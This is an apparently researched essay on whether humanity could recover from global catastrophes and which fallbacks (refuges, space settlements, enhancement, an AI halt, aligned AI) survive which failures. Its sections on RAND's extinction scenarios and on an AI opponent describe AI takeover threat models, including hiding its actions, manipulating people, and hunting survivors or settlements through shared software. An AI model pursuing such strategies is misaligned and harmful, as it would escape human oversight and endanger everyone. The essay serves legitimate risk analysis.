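A pandemic would leave buildings, machines and the climate untouched, so it would be easier to recover from than a nuclear war with the same death toll. But a commenter on Rodriguez's article argued that if a disease were on course to kill half the population, workers in essential industries would stay at home and industrial civilization would collapse. The commenter had looked into whether soldiers could replace them and thought it wasn't feasible. Fear of infection might also prevent people from cooperating in groups larger than about 100, and hungry survivors might hunt the best food animals to extinction. Rodriguez considers whether small groups would avoid one another until each became too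 small to last, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a whole generation.

A virus that kills quickly tends to run out of people to infect, but some other organisms might not. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports their concern that such bacteria could escape both predators and immune systems, infecting people, animals and plants. Survivors would then have to grow crops in an environment that remained infectious. A threat can therefore persist without any intelligence behind it, though it wouldn't search for people who had escaped or change its methods when they found a defence.

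### Knowledge, fuel and ores

People can survive for thousands of years without rebuilding industry. In a second study, Rodriguez asked whether survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would regain modern technology. She wrote the study in 2019 and 2020 and later published it as an outdated draft, warning that parts of it are probably wrong.

Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects people to reinvent it wherever the climate allows. Industry is less certain because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention. Historians can't tell from one case how rare that combination was. Rodriguez's best guess is that a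 farming society would take about 10,000 years to industrialize without help from an earlier civilization, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000 years.

Survivors could, however, take engines apart to see how they work, and read about chemistry and crop rotation. Good farming methods would let one agricultural worker feed five other people, who could then do different work. Rodriguez estimates that these advantages would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Her best estimate for the whole process is therefore 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

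She then calculates the chance that humanity survives long enough to recover. She takes the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes as 1 in 870,000, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have existed. This gives a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. But the calculation assumes that people will eventually recover unless a natural disaster kills them first. It doesn't allow for a society that never industrializes or that destroys itself on the way. ÓhÉigeartaigh also notes Seth Baum's warning that the long survival of early humans may be a poor guide for people who depend on fragile modern systems.

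The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised Rodriguez on her research, makes a similar case for resilience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points to Hiroshima, which became a thriving city again after the atomic bomb, and thinks civilization would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. Hiroshima is encouraging evidence about how people behave after a disaster, but the city could get supplies from the rest of Japan and the wider world, while survivors of a global collapse might have no outside help.

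MacAskill shares Bostrom's worry that survivors would find too little easily reached coal to industrialize again. Using up coal matters more than mining out most metals, because burned coal can't be recovered. Survivors could collect iron and copper from buildings and cables, often in a purer form than ore. They could also make charcoal from wood, but the trees would compete with crops for land.

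Phosphorus, an essential ingredient of fertilizer, is a less urgent concern. *A quick review of resource depletion* cites the researcher John Halstead's estimate that the reserves would last at least 6,000 years. His estimate doesn't show how much people could dig out with hand tools, but small farms could get by with crushed animal bones as fertilizer. Rodriguez expects that scarcer natural resources would slow recovery, but that leftover goods and knowledge would more than make up for it.

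Ord has likewise said that he expects industrial civilization to return more easily the second time. This is plausible for technologies that people have already invented, though old designs may be less useful if they require materials that have become scarce, as modern computers require cheap plastics. To become safer than their predecessors, survivors would also have to develop technology that their predecessors lacked, and they could not learn how to do this from old books.

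A good chance of recovering from one collapse doesn't guarantee a safe future, because repeated collapses would make depletion more serious. To use invented numbers, if humanity has a 90% chance of recovering each time, it has about a 73% chance of recovering from three collapses in a row. If depletion lowers the chance to 70% for the second collapse and 50% for the third, the combined chance is only about 32%.

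Since writing her draft, Rodriguez has come to think permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely. Her main reason is climate change, which might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. The high temperatures could last for hundreds of thousands of years. Burning fossil fuels may thus hinder a future recovery both by using up the fuel and by worsening the climate for survivors.

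### RAND's three scenarios

The disasters discussed so far could cause extinction as a side effect. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND asked whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample in which AI used nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They didn't estimate how likely an AI system was to try, and they didn't count a collapse that left some people alive.

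Some people would survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and they might be able to rebuild. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the farmland.

The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100%. The hard part would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. An AI system would have to find these people and infect them, or kill them in some other way.

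The clearest threat came from gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes would make the whole planet too hot for people, and industry already produces more plastic than that every year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND team's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat" and might disprove their hypothesis. The team was unsure what AI would contribute, however, since people could also make the gases.

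Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- the goal of causing human extinction;
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died.

These requirements are hard to meet, but combining attacks would make each one easier. The team noted that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. They also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could be in great danger even if enough people survived the first attack.

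ÓhÉigeartaigh's review reaches similar conclusions about the separate hazards. It treats nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly and a natural pandemic as very unlikely to be the main cause. It reports wide disagreement about engineered pathogens. Two researchers called the risk of extinction extremely low in 2017, while Ord's estimate for the next hundred years was 1 in 30. The most direct route it describes from AI to extinction is losing control of a system with superhuman planning ability, which might reshape the environment without regard for people. Such a system could cause extinction without having it as a goal, which casts some doubt on the first of RAND's four requirements.

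### An opponent that remains

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that a superintelligence might use weapons the RAND team hadn't considered. It also argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, which had about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that took control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

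The main reason for thinking that people could not recover from an AI takeover is that the AI would still be there. After a nuclear war, the warheads that have exploded can do no more damage. After most pandemics, the virus disappears or the survivors become immune, so here too the danger from the original disaster falls while people rebuild. A superintelligence that had taken over would have a reason to stop people from rebuilding anything that threatened its control, such as an army or a rival AI system. Knowledge and factories would help the survivors only as far as the AI allowed.

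An opponent trying to wipe out the survivors would greatly change Rodriguez's calculation. Suppose recovery takes 1,000 years. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, the survivors have a 99.9% chance of lasting that long. If an opponent has a 1% chance of wiping them out each year, that chance falls to less than 1 in 20,000. Having many separate groups would not help much, because the same opponent could search for all of them.

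The Dutch example supports only part of the argument. The country surrendered quickly, but foreign armies freed it five years later. A takeover of the whole world would leave no foreign armies, so people would have to free themselves or wait for the AI to fail. Even a constant 0.1% chance of regaining their freedom each year would give them a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. A takeover is permanent only if the AI can kill everyone first or reduce their chance of escape almost to zero.

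An AI system also has to keep itself running. Computers need electricity, replacement parts and cooling, which people now provide. The RAND team thought that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI system that attacked too early might therefore destroy itself and leave the survivors in the same position as after any other pandemic.

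A capable system would presumably foresee this and keep people alive until robots could replace them. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it might hire people or manipulate them through the media. During this period, people would have lost control but would still have some power, because the AI would need their labour. Whether they could use it would depend on whether they knew what was happening and could act together. The argument that the loss of control would be permanent is therefore strongest when the AI no longer needs human labour, and much weaker before then.

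The argument also assumes that the AI would try to stay in control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more resources and freedom of action can help a system achieve almost any objective, but this doesn't mean every capable system will seek power. A misaligned system might do one very destructive thing and then stop. Survivors would then have no opponent, and their prospects would depend on how much damage the system had done.

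### AI disasters short of a takeover

Most of the AI disasters in the previous section would leave survivors with no AI opponent. If terrorists used a language model to make a virus, survivors would face the aftermath of a pandemic. If bad advice from an AI system led to a nuclear war, they would face a nuclear winter. In either case, the AI system wouldn't pursue them and would probably stop working when the power failed. "AI catastrophe" is therefore too broad a category for any general claim about recovery.

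The estimates in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an essay competition, separate the two kinds. If people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, the essay gives a 26% chance of a global catastrophe related to it:

| | Humans lose control of AI | Humans keep control of AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
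| Recovery possible | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

On these figures, humanity fails to recover from nearly two-thirds of the catastrophes in which it loses control, and from just over a third of the others. But each kind contributes about 6 percentage points to existential risk, because catastrophes without a loss of control are almost twice as common.

The numbers are mostly guesses, and the overall 26% combines predictions from a forecasting website with a separate model of when AGI will arrive. The definition of "no recovery" is also broad, since it includes any dystopia from which humanity has less than an even chance of returning to its earlier level within 1,000 years. People who freed themselves after 2,000 years would have lost a great deal, but not their entire future. With a stricter definition, both figures in the first row might be smaller.

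People might lose control to AI without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually hand over important decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. Everyone might be alive and well fed, with every library and factory intact. Three of the four conditions for recovery would hold, but people still could not recover if they could not change who or what was in charge. They can reverse the handover as long as they keep the right to overrule the systems and have something to replace them with.

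### Ord's rule of thumb

For many risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes, Ord made the simple assumption that a collapse of civilization was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from it. If the risk of direct extinction is 0.1%, the risk of collapse is then 1%. A tenth of collapses are permanent, which adds another 0.1%. The total existential risk is therefore 0.2%, twice the risk of direct extinction.

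More generally, if direct extinction has probability d, collapse is k times as likely, and people recover with probability r, then

existential risk = d × (1 + k × (1 − r)).

Ord's values are k = 10 and r = 0.9, and the result is sensitive to both. The total in the example is 0.11% if people recover from 99% of collapses and 0.6% if they recover from half. Rodriguez's analysis of nuclear war suggests that the risk of direct extinction may also be much smaller than a tenth of the risk of collapse. If the chance of direct extinction is 0.001%, the chance of collapse is 1%, and the chance of recovery is 90%, the total is 0.101%. Almost all of the existential risk then comes from collapses that people survive but never reverse, so stored seeds and technical manuals might matter more than keeping the last few people alive.

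The rule would be misleading for an AI takeover, because the 90% applies only if nobody is trying to prevent the recovery. Ord also said that his estimates left out how these dangers could increase other existential risks. A nuclear crisis could do this, for example, even if it never became a war.

The rule also leaves out what happens after a recovery. Suppose a rebuilt civilization is 10 percentage points more likely to suffer an existential catastrophe than the original was. In Ord's example, humanity has a 0.9% chance of collapsing and then recovering, so this adds 0.09 percentage points to the total existential risk, about as much as the collapses from which humanity never recovers. If the rebuilt civilization is 10 points less likely to suffer one, the total falls by the same amount. A full estimate therefore has to consider whether people would handle dangerous technology better the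 second time.

### The second encounter with AI

A rebuilt civilization would eventually be able to make engineered pathogens and advanced AI again. Its people might be more careful, since they would know that a global catastrophe can happen. But they would probably learn most about the danger that had struck them. The survivors of a nuclear war, for example, would have good reason to fear nuclear weapons but no new experience of misaligned AI. If recovery took many centuries, people might come to treat even the lesson about nuclear weapons as legend.

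Survivors might also trust one another less, which Rodriguez lists among the effects a catastrophe could have everywhere. New states formed while fighting over food might find it harder than present governments do to agree on limits for AI. If fuel and ores were scarce, each state would have another reason to want the advantages of AI before its neighbours had them.

Preserved knowledge would help survivors recover but also bring back the dangers sooner. Survivors who learn from a library how to make vaccines may also learn how to alter a virus, and old research papers would show them that advanced AI was possible and roughly how to build it. People saving these records could try to leave out the most dangerous parts, but these are often hard to separate from the useful ones.

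A nuclear war could delay AI by destroying the factories that make advanced chips. These factories are few and extremely complicated, and they rely on suppliers in many countries, so rebuilding them might take decades even if civilization survived. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger might see the delay as a consolation.

The delay would make people safer only if they used it to prepare. A war that stopped work on AI would also stop most research on how to control it, and might kill the researchers. The other dangers would continue, and ÓhÉigeartaigh expects a nuclear war to severely weaken the world's ability to respond to them. Some existing chips and copies of AI models might survive, which would give whoever found them an advantage over everyone else and a reason to work in secret. To be better prepared when the factories reopened, the survivors would have to study how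 to make AI safe at a time when most of them would be needed on farms.

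## What other routes to survival exist, and which failures close them?

Most preparations have to happen before a catastrophe, because survivors who have to grow their own food will have little time for research. People have proposed refuges on Earth, settlements in space, more capable human minds, an enforced halt to dangerous AI development, and aligned AI. Refuges and settlements would help people live through a catastrophe, while a halt would prevent one kind of catastrophe. Enhanced minds and aligned AI might help with either, but neither exists yet.

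### Refuges on Earth

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, considers well-stocked shelters whose permanent staff would know how to rebuild civilization after a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid collision. Permanent staff matter most in a pandemic, because an engineered virus might spread for weeks before anyone noticed it, and people who entered the shelter after the alarm could bring it in.

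If nobody outside survived, a refuge would need at least the 100 to 1,000 people that Rodriguez thinks are necessary to repopulate the Earth. A thousand people living mainly on grain would eat about 2,200 tonnes in ten years, the longest that a severe nuclear winter might last. That grain costs less than $1 million at ordinary prices. The building, the air filters and the wages of people willing to live there would probably cost far more.

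The safest refuges would need nothing from the surface, including air, sunlight and crops. According to *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), this would protect the occupants from the catastrophe and from dangerous survivors. It would also make the refuge harder to build. The occupants could make food chemically instead of growing it. They would also have to remove the heat from their bodies and machines, for example by running pipes through the surrounding ground or building the refuge near flowing groundwater or in ice.

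Beckstead finds that refuges would be a poor bargain for saving lives but might be a very good one for making future generations possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refuge for 500 people costs $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all of them. On average it saves half a life, at $2 billion per life. If it also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing human extinction, and a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived, then on average it makes 10 million future lives possible, at $100 each. The $100 figure matters only to someone who thinks that people should pay to bring future generations into existence, so voters who care mainly about people alive today have little reason to fund a refuge.

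The benefit of a refuge also depends on whether other people would survive anyway. *Islands as refuges for surviving* reports that Beckstead and Karim Jebari found most catastrophes either too small or too large for refuges to help. Rodriguez's example of 80 separate groups of survivors shows why. Suppose a refuge has a 50% chance of lasting, independently of the groups. If each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the refuge lowers the probability of extinction from about 0.02% to 0.01%. If each group has a 99% chance, the refuge lowers the probability from 45% to 22%. A refuge doesn't help if the disaster would kill everyone inside it too.

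*Improving disaster shelters to increase the chances of recovery* (Beckstead, 2014) lists what already serves partly as a refuge, namely government and private shelters, submarine crews, people in very remote places and largely uncontacted peoples. Beckstead concluded that better refuges would probably be of limited value and that it was more promising to prevent pandemics and make farming and industry more resilient. *Islands as refuges for surviving*, by contrast, ranks converted nuclear submarines among the most cost-effective options. No government or company is publicly known to run a refuge intended for rebuilding civilization.

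A whole region can also act as a refuge and, unlike a bunker, can keep its hospitals and factories working. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which both tried hard to keep COVID-19 out. By the time the paper was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia had decided to open its borders. People might keep their borders closed for longer against a deadlier disease, but the two cases suggest that a region can stay isolated for about two years, much less time than the worst nuclear winter would last.

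A refuge would do little against a superintelligence that was looking for survivors, but it could still help after an AI-assisted pandemic.

### Settlements in space

If humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, it will die out eventually, however small the risk. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that this applies only while a civilization can destroy itself and all its colonies. The danger falls as the civilization spreads. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, people on one planet have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. If people lived on five planets, each with that same risk independent of the others, the chance that at least one population survived would be 90%.

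Distance makes a settlement's fate more independent of Earth's in a pandemic. The journey to Mars takes more than six months with present rockets, so travellers carrying a deadly virus would probably fall ill on the way. The Moon is only about three days away, so people there would need to quarantine new arrivals. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns that separation isn't enough against biological threats. A settlement would also need to contain outbreaks and have different ways of doing essential jobs in case one failed.

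Distance would probably not protect a settlement from a hostile superintelligence. A radio message reaches Mars in at most about 22 minutes, and everyone there would depend on computers to keep the air breathable. If those computers ran the same software as computers on Earth, an attacker could disable both. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* therefore recommends varied control systems and independent safety mechanisms. Even if these worked, a superintelligence that controlled Earth's industry could build spacecraft and reach the settlement. It could also follow settlers to another star, though that would take longer.

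A settlement beyond Earth protects humanity only once it can survive without deliveries. Until then, a war on Earth could stop the launches that bring medicines, machine parts and computer chips, and the settlers might die too. The only people living in space in 2026 are small crews on space stations, and they rely on regular supplies. No one knows how long independence would take. If it took a century, and the risk of a catastrophe that ended the deliveries was 0.2% a year (an invented figure), the chance of losing the settlement before it could survive on its own would be about 18%.

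A smaller project could preserve knowledge sooner. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes storing data on the Moon, and suggests that several countries share the project to make it less vulnerable in a war between great powers. It acknowledges that any recovery using the archive would depend on how self-sufficient the early settlements are. Settlers would also need spacecraft, energy and manufacturing to bring the knowledge back to Earth and use it.

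For most disasters, it would be easier to protect people on Earth than off it. Even during a nuclear winter, Earth would have air pressure, normal gravity and accessible water. If astronomers found a dangerous asteroid early enough, a spacecraft might be able to deflect it, and people might not need a refuge. In a NASA test, a spacecraft hit a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and changed the smaller one's orbital period by 33 minutes.

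### Enhanced and emulated minds

If some people were much more intelligent, humanity might be better at surviving every other danger. People could try to enhance human brains with drugs or genetic changes, or emulate a brain by scanning it in detail and running it on a computer. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky discusses the idea that such people should exceed human intelligence before an AI system does. He asks whether this is possible before asking whether it is desirable, because people can easily become attached to an option they don't have.

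Yudkowsky first looks at emulation, which he thinks would come too late. He considers advanced molecular nanotechnology the most likely way to scan a brain neuron by neuron, and it could probably also build a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. Neuroscientists would have detailed pictures of brain circuits years before anyone could run a complete scan, and they would have to understand what those circuits did to make the emulated person smarter. By then they would have more computing power, and probably more knowledge of how minds work, than they needed to build an AI. He compares the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would take so much knowledge of flight that building the aircraft would be easier.

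The human brain also did not evolve to be modified. A small change in its chemistry can cause serious mental illness, and the danger of insanity grows as a mind moves further from the normal human range. A malicious enhanced person could do great harm, perhaps by building a self-improving AI. But a kind person already has all the moral complexity that programmers would have to give an AI. Yudkowsky grants this advantage but thinks engineers could design an AI from the start to improve itself safely.

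Milder enhancement avoids some of these dangers but gains much less. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would leave them within the existing human range, and it might be easier to find an exceptionally gifted person and persuade them to work on the problem. Even gifted people take years to learn a subject, and Yudkowsky expected regulators to forbid the necessary experiments.

His main conclusion is that if enhancement turns out to be easier than AI, researchers who worked on making AI safe will have lost little, but if AI turns out to be easier, waiting for enhanced people to solve the problem could be fatal. He therefore refused to postpone his own work on AI, though he said he might change jobs if someone found a safer and faster way to enhance people.

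One step of this argument now looks weaker, because scientists have learned to map brains without nanotechnology. They slice the brains thinly and photograph the slices with electron microscopes, a possibility Yudkowsky mentioned in a footnote. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. But a human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a map of the connections isn't a working mind. AI has advanced much faster, which supports his prediction about timing even though the technology developed differently.

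Bostrom was more favourable in *Superintelligence* (2014). He accepted that smarter people would speed up work on AI, but argued they would probably help even more with controlling it. People can improve most technologies by trial and error, but may get only one chance to control a superintelligence, so they have to rely on foresight. He also thought people might understand a brain emulation better than an artificial mind, and that it would start with human motives. But research on emulation could help someone build an unsafe AI modelled on the brain. Even if emulation succeeded, people would still face the transition to AI later.

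Interest in enhancement has grown again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might eventually work out how to build it safely. By then, companies including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering prospective parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. Choosing among a few embryos can raise intelligence only modestly, and a child born in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052. Unless AI progress is very slow, enhancement can help only if the halt lasts for decades, so if the halt failed, people would lose both routes.

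### A halt to dangerous AI development

A halt would protect people from a misaligned superintelligence but not from a nuclear war or a natural pandemic. How much cooperation a halt needs depends on what a single violator could do. Yudkowsky distinguishes strategies that a small group can carry out alone, those that need most people to cooperate, and those that need everyone to. In 2008 he thought that halting a technology usually needed everyone's cooperation and was therefore practically impossible.

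A halt may be less demanding today because only a few factories produce the most advanced chips. An agreement among the countries that control those factories and the largest data centres could cover most of the danger. But inspectors outside a data centre can't easily tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing development. According to Channels Television's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), the company said that companies in several countries would have to stop together under rules they could verify, and that AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

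Some politicians and campaigners go further and call for a ban. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a worldwide prohibition because people have no technical way to control much more intelligent systems. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that American lawmakers introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. Such a law would not bind other countries. Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders had already urged the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty.

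The heads of the leading companies have asked for a slowdown instead. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

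OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei explained that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that pauses alone for longer than its lead lets a competitor overtake it. The year or two that Amodei wants is at least as long as the greatest lead he describes, so his plan needs Chinese companies to cooperate or some other way to slow them. He favours restricting their access to advanced chips.

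These pauses show that companies will accept some delay even when it hurts them. OpenAI said its pause weakened its competitive position. Anthropic's share price rose by nearly 16% on the day of its announcement, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that funds tracking a stock index had to buy the shares that day.

The pauses are weaker evidence that companies could maintain a halt. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects at Anthropic continued. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, so they must take the company's word for the delay. Anthropic also decides when it has made enough progress to continue. Evaluators inside the company could check such claims, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *On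 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he wants to prevent authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes people can build it safely. He now wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block dangerous models. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

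On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and as human capabilities grow, so enhancing people could eventually justify more powerful AI. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies. It also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. In the proposal, OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

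Governments have made less progress than the companies. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States and China would hold talks by November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He also said that they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents and expected to share methods for testing models before release.

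An incident channel doesn't restrict what either country builds. The policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents and then agree on which ones were serious enough to share. A treaty would need much more detailed information from the same companies. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought that September's modest agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. A few companies have already slowed down briefly, so that much is feasible, but a verified international halt would need inspection powers that neither government has offered.

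### Aligned AI

Yudkowsky thought that an aligned superintelligence with molecular nanotechnology could solve almost any problem that rearranging matter or creative thinking can solve. It might design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, or stop a self-copying robot that human engineers could not. No other route could protect against so many dangers. But people would have to align the system before it became too powerful to correct, and it would need electricity and many chips.

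By late 2026, AI capabilities were advancing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress on alignment is harder to measure. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and it has little reason to exaggerate this problem because it sells such models. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why.

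An aligned system might also fail as a fallback. OpenAI argues that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence if they could no longer understand it. They might then survive every other danger but be unable to choose their own future.

If someone builds a misaligned superintelligence first, aligned AI might still help, depending on how far ahead the first system is. Yudkowsky thought one system would probably improve so suddenly that it would determine the future before any other could catch up. An aligned system built later would then come too late to help. If progress is gradual, many systems might have similar abilities, and the aligned ones could help people contain the others. This would fail if a single misaligned system could still cause a global catastrophe, as one person with a sufficiently deadly virus might.

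### Which failures close which routes

Emulation, aligned AI and space settlements all need advanced computer chips, so losing the factories that make those chips could close all three routes. That loss would make a halt to AI development easier to enforce, because nobody could build large new AI systems. A halt would be too late after a misaligned superintelligence had taken over.

The table shows whether people could still use each route after each failure. It assumes that every failure is severe but leaves some people alive, that the superintelligence resists the survivors, and that space settlements still depend on Earth. Cells marked with an asterisk are inferences; the others follow arguments in the works discussed above.

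| Route | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Misaligned superintelligence | Loss of advanced industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuges on Earth | Open: stored food can outlast the cold | Open: isolation works if it begins early enough | Closed*: the AI can search for people | Weakened*: stores remain, but filters and machines wear out |
| Space settlements | Weakened: war can interrupt launches | Weakened*: distance keeps the disease out, but deliveries may stop | Closed*: signals and spacecraft can reach the settlers | Closed*: no rockets or replacement parts |
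| Enhanced or emulated minds | Weakened*: laboratories and clinics are lost | Weakened*: many researchers die | Closed: enhancement comes too late | Closed*: no computers for emulation or clinics for enhancement |
| Halt to AI development | Weakened*: inspections end, though AI projects may end too | Weakened*: governments have fewer inspectors | Closed*: the dangerous system already exists | Open*: nobody can make the necessary chips |
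| Aligned AI | Weakened*: data centres and chip factories are damaged | Weakened*: computers survive but lack workers | Closed, unless aligned systems of similar ability can resist | Closed*: no new chips, and the old ones fail |

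## Does it matter which dangerous technology arrives first?

Aligned AI might protect people against more dangers than any other fallback, so it would be most useful if it arrived before the other dangers grew. But a misaligned superintelligence would remove almost every fallback, which is a reason to wait until people know how to align one. Humanity's chances depend on both the order in which technologies arrive and the date of superintelligence, and getting superintelligence before the other dangers grow may mean building it earlier than would otherwise be best.

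### Whether one success helps with the next

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether AI or molecular nanotechnology should come first. People who thought about nanotechnology usually hoped to develop defences before weapons. He worried that this would be very hard, because an attack tends to need less sophisticated technology than a defence against it. Soldiers had guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox before anyone had a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

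Yudkowsky thought that the right order depended mainly on whether success with one technology would help people deal with the other, and little on how dangerous each one is. He expected an aligned AI to help considerably with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone align an AI. Nanotechnology might even do harm, because it could produce extremely powerful computers, which would let people build an AI with less understanding of how it works. He therefore preferred aligned AI to come first, other things being equal.

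The product formula shows why the size of the AI risk drops out of this comparison. Write a for the risk from AI, n for the risk from nanotechnology without an aligned AI to help, and m for the smaller risk with one. The chance of surviving both technologies is

- (1 − a) × (1 − m) if AI comes first;
- (1 − n) × (1 − a) if nanotechnology comes first.

The factor 1 − a appears in both lines, so AI should come first whenever m is smaller than n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from AI is 20% and that aligned AI cuts the risk from nanotechnology from 10% to 1%. The chance of survival is then 79.2% with AI first and 72% with nanotechnology first. If the risk from AI is 60%, these figures fall to 39.6% and 36%, but AI should still come first. If nanotechnology also raises the risk from AI from 20% to 30%, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first falls from 72% to 63%.

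The factor cancels only if AI is equally dangerous in both orders, apart from any effect nanotechnology has on it. Suppose AI can arrive first only if people rush it, and rushing raises its risk from 20% to 30%. The chance of survival is then 69.3% with AI first, compared with 72% with nanotechnology first. People could slow nanotechnology instead, but Yudkowsky thought it much harder to slow a technology than to speed one up. He wanted aligned AI before nanotechnology, which is different from wanting any AI soon, so his preference about order is compatible with his later call for a halt to AI development.

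By the same test, human enhancement should come before AI, since smarter people would be better at aligning an AI and at most other things. But Yudkowsky doubted that enhancement would come in time.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argued that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. If superintelligence arrives before nanotechnology, people may avoid the danger from nanotechnology altogether, but if nanotechnology arrives first, they have to survive both. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimize the overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

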